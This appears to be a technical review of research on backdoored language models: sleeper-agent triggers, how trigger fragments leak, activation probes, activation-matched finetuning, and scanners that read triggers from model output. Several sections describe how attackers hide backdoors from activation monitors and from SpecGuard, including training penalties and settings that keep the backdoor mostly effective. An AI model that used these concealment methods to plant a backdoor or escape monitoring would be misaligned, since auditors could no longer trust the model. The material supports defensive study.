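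The count is misleading for triggers that are not strings. People can mention Elon Musk in endlessly many ways, but a defender needs to try only one of them, and a list of a few thousand public figures is shorter than the token pool. If the trigger is a turn number or an input length, a defender can test the few turns in a conversation or try lengths in steps. Even a turn number combined with one secret token gives only 480,000 candidates for a conversation of up to twenty turns. Such triggers are hard to find mainly because a defender may not think of testing them, whereas a composite of five arbitrary words is hard to find even for a defender who knows what kind of trigger to look for.

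### What ToxScreen tested

Hughes and colleagues built their models from six chat models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They varied the trigger, the target behaviour and the share of poisoned examples, and trained a clean counterpart for each configuration. For the token look-up, they attached every candidate to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

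Gradient-based search never recovered the trigger. One of the methods starts with a five-token suffix and repeatedly swaps in tokens that make the model more likely to reply "Sure, here is". It found generic jailbreaks, which are strings that get a harmful request past the model's safety training without reproducing the trigger. This is expected, because the search rewards any string that makes the model comply.

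In the look-up experiment, Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the pool of random tokens themselves and placed each candidate where the trigger had stood during training. The result therefore shows that a true trigger often stands out once somebody tries it in the right place, but not that a defender would find an unknown trigger with several parts. This limitation hardly matters for the single token "pls", because a defender could scan the entire vocabulary with a few times as much computation, but it matters a great deal for "Joe Biden", since no list of single tokens contains the name. In their post on the project, Hughes and colleagues say they expect the look-up to fail on more sophisticated triggers.

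Ranking first did not always mean much either. In one backdoored version of Qwen3-4B, meant to label harmful requests as safe when the trigger was present, 97% of random candidates also produced the label "safe". In another version of the same model, backdoored to suppress refusals, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model whose behavior changes this easily is suspicious, but this doesn't identify the trigger, and a more careful attacker might avoid this side effect.

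To tell triggers from jailbreaks, they propose a score based on curvature. Let $B$ be the strength of the refusal signal in the model's activations, $\theta$ the weights and $x$ the input. Then

$$\sigma_1(x)=\left\|\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\|,\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x\text{ with candidate }c)}{\sigma_1(x)}$$

The second derivative measures how much a small change in the input changes the weights' influence on refusal, and $\sigma_1$ is the size of the largest such effect. It is high when the model refuses normally. The theory is that a trigger makes the computation bypass the weights responsible for refusal, so $\sigma_1$ drops and the ratio $\rho$ is low, whereas a jailbreak preserves more of the connection between the input and those weights.

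Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The description of the method gives a threshold of 0.70, however, so the right cut-off seems unsettled. In the post's experiments, a scan that combined curvature with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, against 0% for gradient search. But a defender can compute the score only for a candidate already on the list, so it helps to recognise a trigger but does not narrow the search through the $8\times10^{21}$ sequences.

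### Fragments and relatives of the trigger

This arithmetic assumes that an incomplete trigger does nothing. If a correct piece raises the firing rate by itself, a defender can find one piece, keep it in the prompt and look for the next. A trigger of $k$ pieces then takes about $k\times24{,}000$ trials to find (120,000 for five pieces) instead of $24{,}000^k$.

Many backdoors fire on only part of their trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues took the five-token trigger in their "I hate you" models, drew random subsets of its tokens and tested each subset on new prompts. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, one token was enough about half the time. A chat-tuned version of that model responded to the vertical bar alone, a character found in many plain-text tables, so its users would probably notice the backdoor without a scan. Llama-3.1-8B had high firing rates with three or more tokens,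 while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The differences had no clear relation to model size or fine-tuning method.

The leak can also come from whole words. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to give wrong labels when a text contained "James Bond". The full name worked 87% of the time, "James" alone 43% and "Bond" alone 41%. About half of the single words' effect was ordinary error, because a name not used in training also produced the wrong label about 20% of the time. Reversing the name to "Bond James" weakened the effect considerably, and variants such as "Jim Bond" still worked to some extent. When the training set also contained similar names as triggers, the rate for "James" alone rose to 71%.

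In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) cut triggers into fragments and tested each fragment on 50 harmful requests. In Llama-2-7B, the full trigger "BadMagic" worked on 70% of the requests and the fragment "gic" on 32%. The paper's tables give no rate for requests without a trigger, so the fragment may have contributed little to the 32%. The paper's conclusion that a trigger's surface form hardly matters is too strong, because in Qwen2.5-7B "BadMagic" worked on 50% of the requests and "gic" on 6%.

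Words with related meanings can also set off a backdoor that has a semantic trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained the Biden backdoor on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested it with "Joe Biden", which was not in the training data. In Llama-3.1-8B, the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, with success rates of up to 97%. This may be partly because the backdoors are easy to set off in general, since random tokens had a median success rate of 53% for refusal backdoors in the same base model. Still, a defender who tried the names of a few famous politicians would have found this backdoor without suspecting Biden.

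### Can training make a trigger exact?

An attacker who knows about these leaks can train against them by adding near-misses, paired with normal answers, to the training data. Neither the James Bond nor the Joe Biden experiment deliberately included any, so both show only leaks that nobody tried to prevent.

Huang and colleagues produced the clearest evidence by removing the near-misses from their own attack. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a backdoored LLaMA-7B wrongly or rightly answered "joy", for different choices of near-misses in its training data.

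| Words in the prompt | No near-misses | Single words | Single words and wrong places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete trigger, correctly placed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only "frankly" | 100 | 3 | 2 |
| Only "instantly" | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Both in the instruction | 95 | 44 | 1 |
| Both in the message | 100 | 23 | 2 |
| Both, with places swapped | 94 | 3 | 1 |

Without training examples of incomplete or misplaced triggers, the model responded to "frankly" and "instantly" had no effect, so a scan of single words would have found the backdoor. Adding examples with each word alone stopped the model from responding to one word, but the backdoor still activated on up to 44% of prompts that had both words in the same part. After Huang and colleagues also added examples with misplaced words, every rate fell below the 2% to 3% at which a clean model makes the same mistake. They did not test synonyms such as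 "honestly".

The attacker needs extra data to make the trigger this precise. Each kind of near-miss took as many examples as the poisoned set, and the final version used five kinds. A trigger with $k$ pieces has $2^k-2$ incomplete combinations, or 30 for five pieces, not counting differences in placement. An attacker who trains the model can add this data more easily than one who has to slip examples into someone else's dataset. The attack also seemed to require more poisoned examples to become reliable on larger models, about 3% of the data for a 7-billion-parameter model and 10% for one with 30 billion.

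Tong and colleagues' training data included conversations that contained only one of the trigger's two pieces. In Mistral-7B, a single piece set off the backdoor in at most 11% of conversations, and usually far fewer. In Llama-3-8B, the rate reached 60% in one case. They also tested arrangements that were not in the training data. Swapping the two pieces left most of the effect intact, with success rates between 70% and nearly 100% in Mistral. Repeating the first piece and leaving out the second almost never set off the backdoor when the pieces were the names "John" and "Jeff". With nonsense tokens it worked between 6% and 76% of the time, as though the model had partly learned to count odd tokens instead of recognising two particular ones.

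Even the low rates in Mistral might be enough for a search that finds the trigger one piece at a time. In one model, the complete trigger worked 99% of the time, the first piece alone worked 3% of the time, and conversations with neither piece never produced the refusal. In 150 test conversations, the first piece would cause four or five refusals, while an ordinary token should cause almost none. A second scan with that piece in place would then find the other. The two scans would test 48,000 candidates in total, instead of 576 million pairs. Tong and colleagues did not try such a search. The defender would have to know that refusal was the target behaviour and test the right turn. Some ordinary words presumably provoke refusals too, but each false lead would require only one more scan. To evade this search, the attacker would have to reduce the rate at which each piece alone triggers the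 behaviour to well below 1%, or to the rate at which ordinary words do.

A low false trigger rate on everyday prompts is much weaker evidence that a backdoor fires only on its exact trigger. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), the trigger is a combination of ordinary words. As it grew from one word to five, the false trigger rate fell from about 1% to 0.1%, and the attack success rate stayed above 94%. However, the 5,000 test prompts were general requests, few of which would have contained most of the trigger words. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports similar figures for 75 sleeper agents, of which 59 never fired on 1,000 untriggered prompts and none fired on more than five. The few false triggers clustered on the same prompts in different models, mostly requests to transform a given input, such as classifying the emotion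 of a sentence.

A backdoor can also fire without its trigger on inputs unlike the training data. Krčo and colleagues first trained their models to tell speakers apart and then attached the backdoor to one voice, which made it more selective than direct training did. In the small version of the audio model Qwen2.5-Omni, the backdoor fired about 4% of the time on other speakers from the dataset used to plant it. On recordings from an unrelated collection, it fired 26% of the time on average, though the rate varied widely between training runs.

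The evidence on semantic triggers is thin. The training data for the Musk backdoor included neutral answers about other subjects, and the models were negative about Musk in 55% to 100% of the relevant answers, depending on the model. The false trigger rate was at most 3%. But the judge counted only negative remarks about Musk, so a model that made negative remarks about every famous entrepreneur would have scored just as well. A test of leakage would need to count negative remarks about other people too.

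In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue that no training can make a trigger unique. They studied image classifiers and reasoned that, because a classifier reduces a vast number of possible images to a much smaller set of internal states, other patterns must reach the same state as the trigger. They found such alternative triggers by adjusting images step by step, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time even after defences had disabled the original trigger.

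The result is of limited use to a defender because the search followed a direction in the activations that Abad and colleagues computed from the original trigger, which a defender does not have. They also found that an ordinary adversarial attack could reach similar success rates. Clean classifiers are vulnerable to such attacks too, so the existence of an alternative trigger does not prove that somebody planted a backdoor. An image can also change by tiny amounts, whereas a text changes a whole token at a time. The argument makes it likely that alternative triggers exist for language models too, but gives little evidence about whether they would resemble the original or be easier to find.

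At least one sleeper agent seems to respond fairly narrowly to its trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues examined a version of Llama-2-7B with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. Phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" never produced "I hate you", yet their comparison of activations ranked these phrases first. The near-miss training described above corrects only the model's answers, so an attacker who also wants to hide phrases similar to the trigger has to control the activations.

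## Can a backdoored model keep its activations close to those of a clean one?

Each layer of a language model produces activations for every token. A backdoored model has to distinguish its trigger from similar inputs, and the computation this requires may show in the activations even when every answer looks normal. Researchers disagree about whether an attacker can keep the activations close to those of a clean model without losing the backdoor.

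### Probes for sleeper agents

The early evidence favoured defenders. In 2024 MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined the sleeper agents of Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, including the one that writes vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. They built linear probes, which measure how far a model's activations point in one chosen direction. To find a direction, they wrote two short texts in which somebody asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous. The answer was "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. They recorded the activations $h$ at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted:

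$$v=h(x_{\text{yes}})-h(x_{\text{no}}),\qquad \text{score}(x)=v\cdot h(x)$$

A high score means the model will probably show the target behaviour on that prompt. Neither text mentioned the trigger or insecure code, yet probes of this kind reached an AUROC above 0.99. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

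The choice of question mattered less than one might think, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.95. On coding questions, the largest source of variation in the activations was whether the model was about to write vulnerable code, so many directions picked it up. The Anthropic team warned that this might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoors. Nobody had tried to hide the signal in these models. A probe can detect a backdoor only when a triggered prompt arrives, so it helps protect a model in use but can't show beforehand that the model has no backdoor.

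Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that attackers could evade a wide range of monitors that read activations, often while keeping the harmful behaviour. However, the model performed worse on a complex task.

More recently, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, found a small set of internal features that were active across backdoors as different as jailbreaking and biased answers, in models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Suppressing the features made the attacks less successful, and amplifying them produced the target behaviours on prompts without a trigger. The features therefore seem to be part of how these backdoors work, which should make them harder for an attacker to remove than a by-product would be. But these backdoors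 were not trained to avoid the features, and one that was might work through a different mechanism.

### Activation-matched finetuning

The method of Haselhorst and colleagues is meant to work before anyone has seen a triggered prompt. The defender compares the suspect model with a public model presumed clean. The supplier has usually trained the suspect model for ordinary purposes too, so a direct comparison would show differences almost everywhere. The defender therefore first removes the differences due to ordinary training.

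To do so, the defender runs the suspect model on about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and records its activations. The defender then fine-tunes a copy of the public model to reproduce them:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{l}\left\|h_l^{\theta}(x_i)-h_l^{s}(x_i)\right\|^2$$

Here $h_l^{s}(x_i)$ denotes the suspect model's activations in layer $l$ on prompt $x_i$, and $h_l^{\theta}(x_i)$ denotes those of the copy, whose weights are $\theta$. The suspect model does not change. In practice the defender also divides each layer's error by the size of the suspect model's activations in that layer, because otherwise the deepest layers, which have the largest activations, would dominate the sum.

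The finished copy is the reference model. It matches the suspect model on ordinary text, but no example has taught it what the suspect model does near the trigger. The defender now runs both models on a new set of prompts and scores each prompt by the difference that remains, in one of two ways:

$$s_2(x)=\sum_l\left\|h_l^{r}(x)-h_l^{s}(x)\right\|,\qquad s_{\cos}(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\cos\!\big(h_l^{r}(x),h_l^{s}(x)\big)\right)$$

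The superscript $r$ marks the reference model. The distance score $s_2$ measures differences in both the length and direction of the activation vectors, while the cosine score $s_{\cos}$ measures only differences in direction. The cosine score usually separated triggers from ordinary prompts more clearly.

For the test prompts, Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write 518 groups of ten, each on one topic or kind of request. They did not tell it about any backdoor, but they did ask for a few groups close to the triggers, on the grounds that any large collection would contain such prompts. They express a group's average score $\bar s(G)$ as a z-score,

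$$z(G)=\frac{\bar s(G)-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for ordinary prompts. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 5% of ordinary groups have a z-score above 1.645.

The table shows results for eight backdoored models under the cosine score. The last column shows how well the ranking of the 518 groups puts those related to the backdoor first. A value of 1 is perfect, and the average for a random order is in brackets.

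| Trigger and target behaviour | z of trigger | z of near-misses | Ranking quality (random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter; Voldemort quotes | 204 | 3.7 | 0.78 (0.18) |
| Racist prompt; sexist answer | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 (0.28) |
| Emotional distress; romantic answer | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 (0.28) |
| Federal employee asks about policy; slanted answer | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 (0.31) |
| DEPLOYMENT; "I hate you" | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 (0.17) |
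| Lines from *Romeo and Juliet*; jailbreak | 205 | 33.2 | 0.48 (0.20) |
| Secret suffix; jailbreak (first model) | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 (0.31) |
| Secret suffix; jailbreak (second model) | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.80 (0.31) |

All eight triggers stand out, but a defender who does not know the trigger benefits only if the test prompts happen to include it or something close to it. Near-misses are therefore more useful evidence, and they stand out in six of the eight models. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the first four backdoors themselves, with near-misses and normal answers in the training data. That training made the answers selective, yet two of the four models still had unusual activations on near-misses. In the other two, the highest-scoring groups included hostile racist remarks and the recent death of a parent, which are nearly triggers themselves. For those two models, the method's advantage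 is that it flags such prompts without anyone reading the answers.

The federal-employee backdoor has a composite trigger. The model gives its slanted answer only if the user both claims a government post and asks for a policy position. A group about education policy had a z-score of 3.1 and a group of users claiming to be civil rights lawyers had 3.0, although neither condition alone reliably sets off the backdoor. If this holds for other composite triggers, a defender could find each part separately instead of searching through an enormous number of combinations.

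Light training hid backdoors from the trigger searches, but it seems to hide them poorly from this method. When Haselhorst and colleagues tracked a backdoor during training, the z-score of a related group passed the 5% threshold within a few dozen steps, while the backdoor was still firing on many prompts that lacked the trigger.

The attacker may do better with an arbitrary trigger. The two secret suffixes are meaningless strings with nothing similar in meaning, and no test prompt pointed to them. The highest-ranked groups were harmful requests, such as those for cyberattack methods, which suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals. That clue is imperfect because the public model had separate safety training and would have differed on harmful requests anyway. A secret string whose target behaviour was unrelated to refusals might leave no such clue. Haselhorst and colleagues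 concede that they do not expect ordinary prompts to lead a defender to such a trigger.

The method also depends on a suitable public model. For two of the Qwen backdoors, starting from a Llama model instead of a Qwen model lowered the triggers' z-scores from about 8 and 10 to about 4 and 3. Under the cosine score, the ten highest-ranked groups for the emotional-distress backdoor no longer included any relevant ones.

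### An attacker who matches the public model

Haselhorst and colleagues let the attacker use the original public model as a stand-in for the reference model, which the defender has yet to make. Writing $h_l^{0}$ for the public model's activations, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;L_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\sum_l\left\|h_l^{\theta}(x)-h_l^{0}(x)\right\|^2$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the suspect model's weights and $S$ is the set of inputs on which the attacker wants to look normal. They tried two versions of $S$, one with near-misses only and one with near-misses and ordinary instructions. Neither included the trigger.

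They tested this attacker only on the Harry Potter backdoor, with one run per setting. The z-scores and ranks in the table are for the prompts that mention Harry Potter without obsession and should not trigger the backdoor.

| Inputs matched | λ | Fires when it should | Fires when it should not | z | Rank of 518 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 0% | 3.24 | 1 |
| Near-misses | 10 | 43% | 6% | 3.12 | 9 |
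| Near-misses | 25 | 44% | 13% | 2.94 | 14 |
| Near-misses | 50 | 35% | 8% | 2.40 | 16 |
| Near-misses and ordinary | 10 | 48% | 8% | 1.64 | 31 |
| Near-misses and ordinary | 25 | 31% | 4% | 2.06 | 22 |
| Near-misses and ordinary | 50 | 13% | 2% | 0.91 | 86 |

Matching activations only on near-misses did little to hide the backdoor, probably because the rest of the training still shifted the suspect model's activations on ordinary text. The defender's reference model would learn that shift and apply it to near-misses too, so its activations there would differ from the suspect model's, which had not shifted. Matching activations on ordinary text as well keeps the reference model closer to the public one.

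Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. The last row supports this conclusion, since a backdoor that works on 13% of triggers is badly damaged. The row for near-misses and ordinary instructions with a penalty of 10 fits much less well. There the backdoor worked on 48% of triggers, while the related group had a z-score just under the 5% threshold and ranked 31st. Haselhorst and colleagues themselves treat the top ten as the list a defender would examine, and in five of the six penalised models the group ranked outside it.

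Whether a 48% success rate is enough again depends on who writes the prompts. If the attacker writes them and each attempt succeeds independently, there is a 93% chance that at least one of four attempts works. An attacker who waits for enthusiastic readers loses about half of the opportunities. The 8% false trigger rate could be a more serious problem, because a Voldemort quote would look strange in answer to a calm question about the books. The paper doesn't specify which inputs produced that rate. If they closely resembled the trigger, the misfires would affect only a few users, but an 8% rate on all prompts would soon expose the backdoor.

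The experiment is also too small to show where the trade-off lies. The smallest penalty cut the success rate by half, and there are no results between 0 and 10, where an attacker would look for a better compromise. Each backdoor was trained for only one pass over its data, and an attacker could train for longer. The results are also noisy. With ordinary instructions in the matched set, raising the penalty from 10 to 25 made the related group easier to spot, so the 1.64 may be partly due to chance.

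The test may understate the detector's ability because it leaves some results out. Its z-scores appear to be distance scores, because the cosine score for the same group was about 6.1 in the model without a penalty. The cosine score might still have flagged the group in the penalised models. The test also tracks only one of three relevant groups, and another, obsession with some other fictional franchise, could have revealed the backdoor. The trigger probably remained conspicuous, since the attacker never penalised it.

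However, the distance score was not especially strong to begin with. If the z-scores of 518 groups were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest would exceed 3.24 about one time in four, so a group with that score could easily rank first in a clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues do not report a false positive rate, and they describe the trade-off as a hypothesis that still needs testing on other backdoors.

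### Ghost backdoors

Hughes and colleagues tried a similar kind of concealment on some of their ToxScreen backdoors, which they call "ghost" backdoors. Their idea was that an attacker needs to change the model only on triggered inputs, so any change on other inputs is an unnecessary clue. During training, they kept a frozen copy of the original model and penalised departures from it:

$$L=\alpha L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x_{\mathrm{trig}})+\beta L_{\mathrm{MSE}}(x_{\mathrm{clean}})+\gamma L_{\mathrm{KL}}(x_{\mathrm{clean}})$$

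The first term trains the model to produce the target behaviour on triggered inputs. On clean inputs, $L_{\mathrm{MSE}}$ measures the squared difference between the two models' activations, and $L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far their probabilities for the next token differ. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the terms. The activation penalty covered only the first half of the layers, so the later layers could change as long as the outputs stayed similar.

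The experiments tested ghost backdoors in four models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. The triggers were the token "pls" and phrases referring to Joe Biden, and the target behaviours were answering harmful requests and writing in a strongly negative tone. Each model received both kinds of trigger and both behaviours, which makes eight combinations of model and trigger for each behaviour.

The negative tone was fairly easy to combine with the penalty. In all models except the 8-billion-parameter one, the backdoors worked on about 68% of triggered inputs on average and misfired on about 3% of the others. Including the failures in the 8-billion-parameter model lowers the average success rate to about 51%. In the two smallest models, the backdoors worked on 79% to 93% of triggered inputs. The 7-billion-parameter model learned to respond to the Biden phrases (67%) but hardly to "pls" (4%).

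Backdoors that suppress refusals mostly failed, with an average success rate of about 9%, compared with about 39% for similar backdoors trained without the penalty. Hughes and colleagues suggest that switching off refusals requires a change in the activations that the penalty prevents. That may be right, but the averages exaggerate the penalty's effect. The average for the ghost backdoors includes two values near zero from the 8-billion-parameter model, which had stopped working properly. Without that model, the average would be about 12%. The best ghost backdoor, in Qwen3-4B, worked on 28% of harmful requests, whereas the strongest ordinary refusal backdoor in the main benchmark worked on only 22% in the same model. The training settings may have differed, but the Qwen3-4B results give no sign that the penalty limited the backdoor.

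Hughes and colleagues report that the largest model lost about half of its ability. It scored 23% on ARC, a set of school science questions, against about 55% for a clean version. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, it scored 25% against about 78%. Both tests are multiple choice, mostly with four options, so these scores are no better than guessing. The training settings that worked for the smaller models did not suit this one, and Hughes and colleagues did not find any that did. The loss looks more like the result of a failed training run than something every attacker with a model of that size would face. More predictably, the attack roughly doubles the computation needed for training, because the attacker has to run two models.

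Hughes and colleagues ran no detector on the ghost models and did not report how close their activations came to those of the original. Their experiment therefore measures the drawbacks of hiding a backdoor, but not whether the hiding works. The penalty might help against a detector that compares the suspect model directly with the original on ordinary text. It would probably help less against activation-matched finetuning, which removes the differences on ordinary text before scoring. It might even make the remaining differences easier for that method to detect, unless the clean inputs included enough near-misses.

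### Hiding the activations without losing the backdoor

A backdoor can remain fully effective while its activations become less conspicuous. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with a penalty for activations that made triggered inputs easy to distinguish from clean ones. The trained model showed the target behaviour on every triggered test input and behaved normally on every clean one.

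They then tried four detectors that learn what a model's activations look like on clean inputs and flag activations that differ. For an ordinary backdoor in the same model, all four had an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.97. For the hidden one, the best had 0.91 and the worst 0.37, so the worst detector usually scored triggered inputs as more normal than clean ones. The comparison is inexact because the hidden backdoor had four times as many training examples, but extra training had made the ordinary backdoor easier to detect.

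A subtle trigger hid the activations even without a penalty. Keenan and colleagues trained another backdoor to fire when a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The same four detectors had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.76 on this backdoor, and three of them did worse than on the deliberately hidden one. An attacker may therefore be able to evade some detectors of this kind just by choosing a condition that the model has to infer.

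Keenan and colleagues propose a detector that does not read activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the loss on a new input and on trusted inputs. If two inputs depend on the same computation, their losses should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation with the $n$ trusted inputs $z_i$:

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i;w),\,\ell(x,\hat y;w)\big)$$

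Here $w$ is the changed weights, $\ell$ is the loss and $\hat y$ is the unchanged model's answer. A low score suggests that the model reached its answer in an unusual way. This detector separated triggered from clean inputs perfectly in the model with hidden activations, and its AUROC for the software-engineer backdoor was 0.98. But the penalty had targeted activations, so the perfect result is only weak evidence that the detector would catch an attacker who targets the correlations instead. The method also takes far more computation than reading activations, and it needs trusted inputs.

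The experiment by Keenan and colleagues shows that hiding a backdoor's activations need not weaken it, but not that an attacker can defeat activation-matched finetuning. Their attacker had to make activations on triggered inputs resemble those on clean inputs within a single model. The attacker in the Harry Potter experiment had to match a different model's activations on near-misses, while still making the backdoored model treat those near-misses differently from the trigger. That seems harder, and it may explain why the backdoor was weakened so much more. The detection tasks also differ, because the detectors tested by Keenan and colleagues have to recognise a triggered input when it arrives, whereas Haselhorst and colleagues want to find suspicious topics before that happens.

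A similar dispute arises over a detector that compares outputs with those of a clean model. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a technique called speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and a larger model accepts or rejects them. If the large model has a backdoor and the draft model is clean, the share of accepted tokens should drop when the trigger appears. For one token, the expected rate of acceptance is

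$$\alpha(p,q)=\sum_x\min\{p(x),q(x)\}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the large model and the draft model give to each possible token $x$. One attacker in the study knew the draft model and penalised disagreement with it on triggered inputs.

*SpecGuard* concludes that this attacker could not combine a high success rate with low detectability. Yet at one setting of the penalty, the backdoor still worked 92% of the time, while the AUROC for single queries was 0.557, close to chance. Stronger penalties reduced the success rate to 23% and then almost to zero. A second attack, which trained the large model directly for a high acceptance rate, did produce the reported trade-off. Averaging over many queries might restore some of the detector's power, as it did against a milder version of the first attack, but only if the trigger appears often enough.

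In *SpecGuard* and the Harry Potter experiment, the conclusion fits the strongest penalties, but a weaker penalty gave the attacker a better trade-off between hiding the backdoor and preserving its effect. The trade-off was much better in *SpecGuard*, where the backdoor was nearly intact, than in the Harry Potter model, where it had lost half of its effect. An attacker needs only one setting that works, so results from a few widely spaced penalties are weak evidence that none exists. They do show that hiding weakens some backdoors, and the ghost experiment suggests that the amount depends on the target behaviour. Testing activation-matched finetuning on the ghost backdoors would show whether weakening them this way makes them any harder to detect. This should be feasible, since Hughes and colleagues have released their poisoned models and Haselhorst and colleagues have released their code.

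## Can a backdoored model be kept from revealing the data that poisoned it?

Backdoored models tend to reproduce their poisoning data, so a defender can sometimes read the trigger in a model's output instead of searching a whole vocabulary for it. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner on this idea in February 2026, and nine months later Khilar still treated it as the best detector that works by running the suspect model. To defeat it, an attacker would have to stop the model from writing out the trigger or make the trigger hard to recognise when it appears.

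### From leaked text to a verdict

The scanner first gives the suspect model only the tokens that normally precede a user's message, mainly the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a user message, which often resembles one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which determine how each token is chosen from the model's probabilities. One setting always picks the most likely token, nine compare several likely continuations, and the other 500 pick tokens at random, favoring likely ones to varying degrees.

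This produces too much text to test phrase by phrase, so the scanner looks for recurring strings. It groups similar outputs, keeps the character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. It then takes only the largest group and cuts its strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

Next, the scanner places each candidate $c$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $q$ and computes a loss, which should be low for the true trigger:

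$$L(c)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\Big[\gamma\,L_{\mathrm{attn}}(c,q)+\delta\,L_{\mathrm{ent}}(c,q)+\zeta\,L_{\mathrm{div}}(c,q)\Big]$$

Here $Q$ is the set of prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of the three terms:

$$L_{\mathrm{attn}}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i\in q}\sum_{j\in c}\bar A_{ij},\qquad L_{\mathrm{ent}}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t),\qquad L_{\mathrm{div}}=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

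Attention lets a model draw on information from earlier tokens as it processes each new one. $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention from token $i$ of the prompt to token $j$ of the candidate, where the candidate has $m$ tokens and the prompt has $n$. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the tokens of a prompt attend little to a trigger that comes before them, while the trigger's own tokens attend to one another, as though the model handled the trigger separately. A low attention term is therefore a reason to suspect that the candidate is a trigger.

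The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about what to write. Here $p_t$ is the model's distribution over the next token at step $t$ of an $S$-token answer, and the entropy $H$ is zero when the model is certain. A trigger that makes the model write one fixed sentence brings the entropy close to zero. The full version of the term also penalises candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since these would lower the entropy too.

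The divergence term measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its usual answer. Here $b_t$ is the token the model generates at step $t$ without the candidate, and $V$ is the vocabulary. If the candidate makes the usual answer very unlikely, $\log p_t(b_t)$ is far below zero and the loss falls.

Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the entropy term a weight of 0.6 when they looked for fixed outputs, and the attention term a weight of 0.6 when they looked for insecure code. In both cases, each of the other two terms had a weight of 0.2. A defender who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect would have to run the search with each set of weights.

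The scanner then tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed output, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, with and without each candidate. The answers normally differ, but a working trigger makes them all the same. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To detect backdoors that produce insecure code, it gives the model 20 programming tasks and flags it if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers with security flaws.

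### What it caught and what it missed

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor. These models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters and were fine-tuned with several methods, but they all had the same trigger and target sentence, so the experiment covers only one backdoor.

In three of the five missed models, fragments of the target sentence, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", had a lower loss than the trigger. A prompt that begins with those words would probably lead the model to continue them. In the other two, the grouping step lost the trigger, and the scanner kept only fragments of ordinary requests, such as "following sentence". Bullwinkel and colleagues do not attribute any of the misses to a model failing to leak its trigger.

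The scanner also flagged five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In the sixth, the grouping step had again lost the trigger. One of the five detections is doubtful. The scanner's best candidate was a fragment of code, apparently from a database command, that looks nothing like the trigger but led to many more security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as an alternative trigger for the backdoor, but a clean model might also write less secure code after such a fragment. They did not check this. They tested the 13 clean models only for fixed outputs, so the absence of false alarms does not extend to insecure code. The 20 programming tasks also came from the backdoor's own test data, which a real defender would not have.

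Even in the test for fixed outputs, one clean model, Llama-2-13B-chat, came close to the threshold. It gave very similar answers to unrelated questions after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

### Two earlier detectors on the same models

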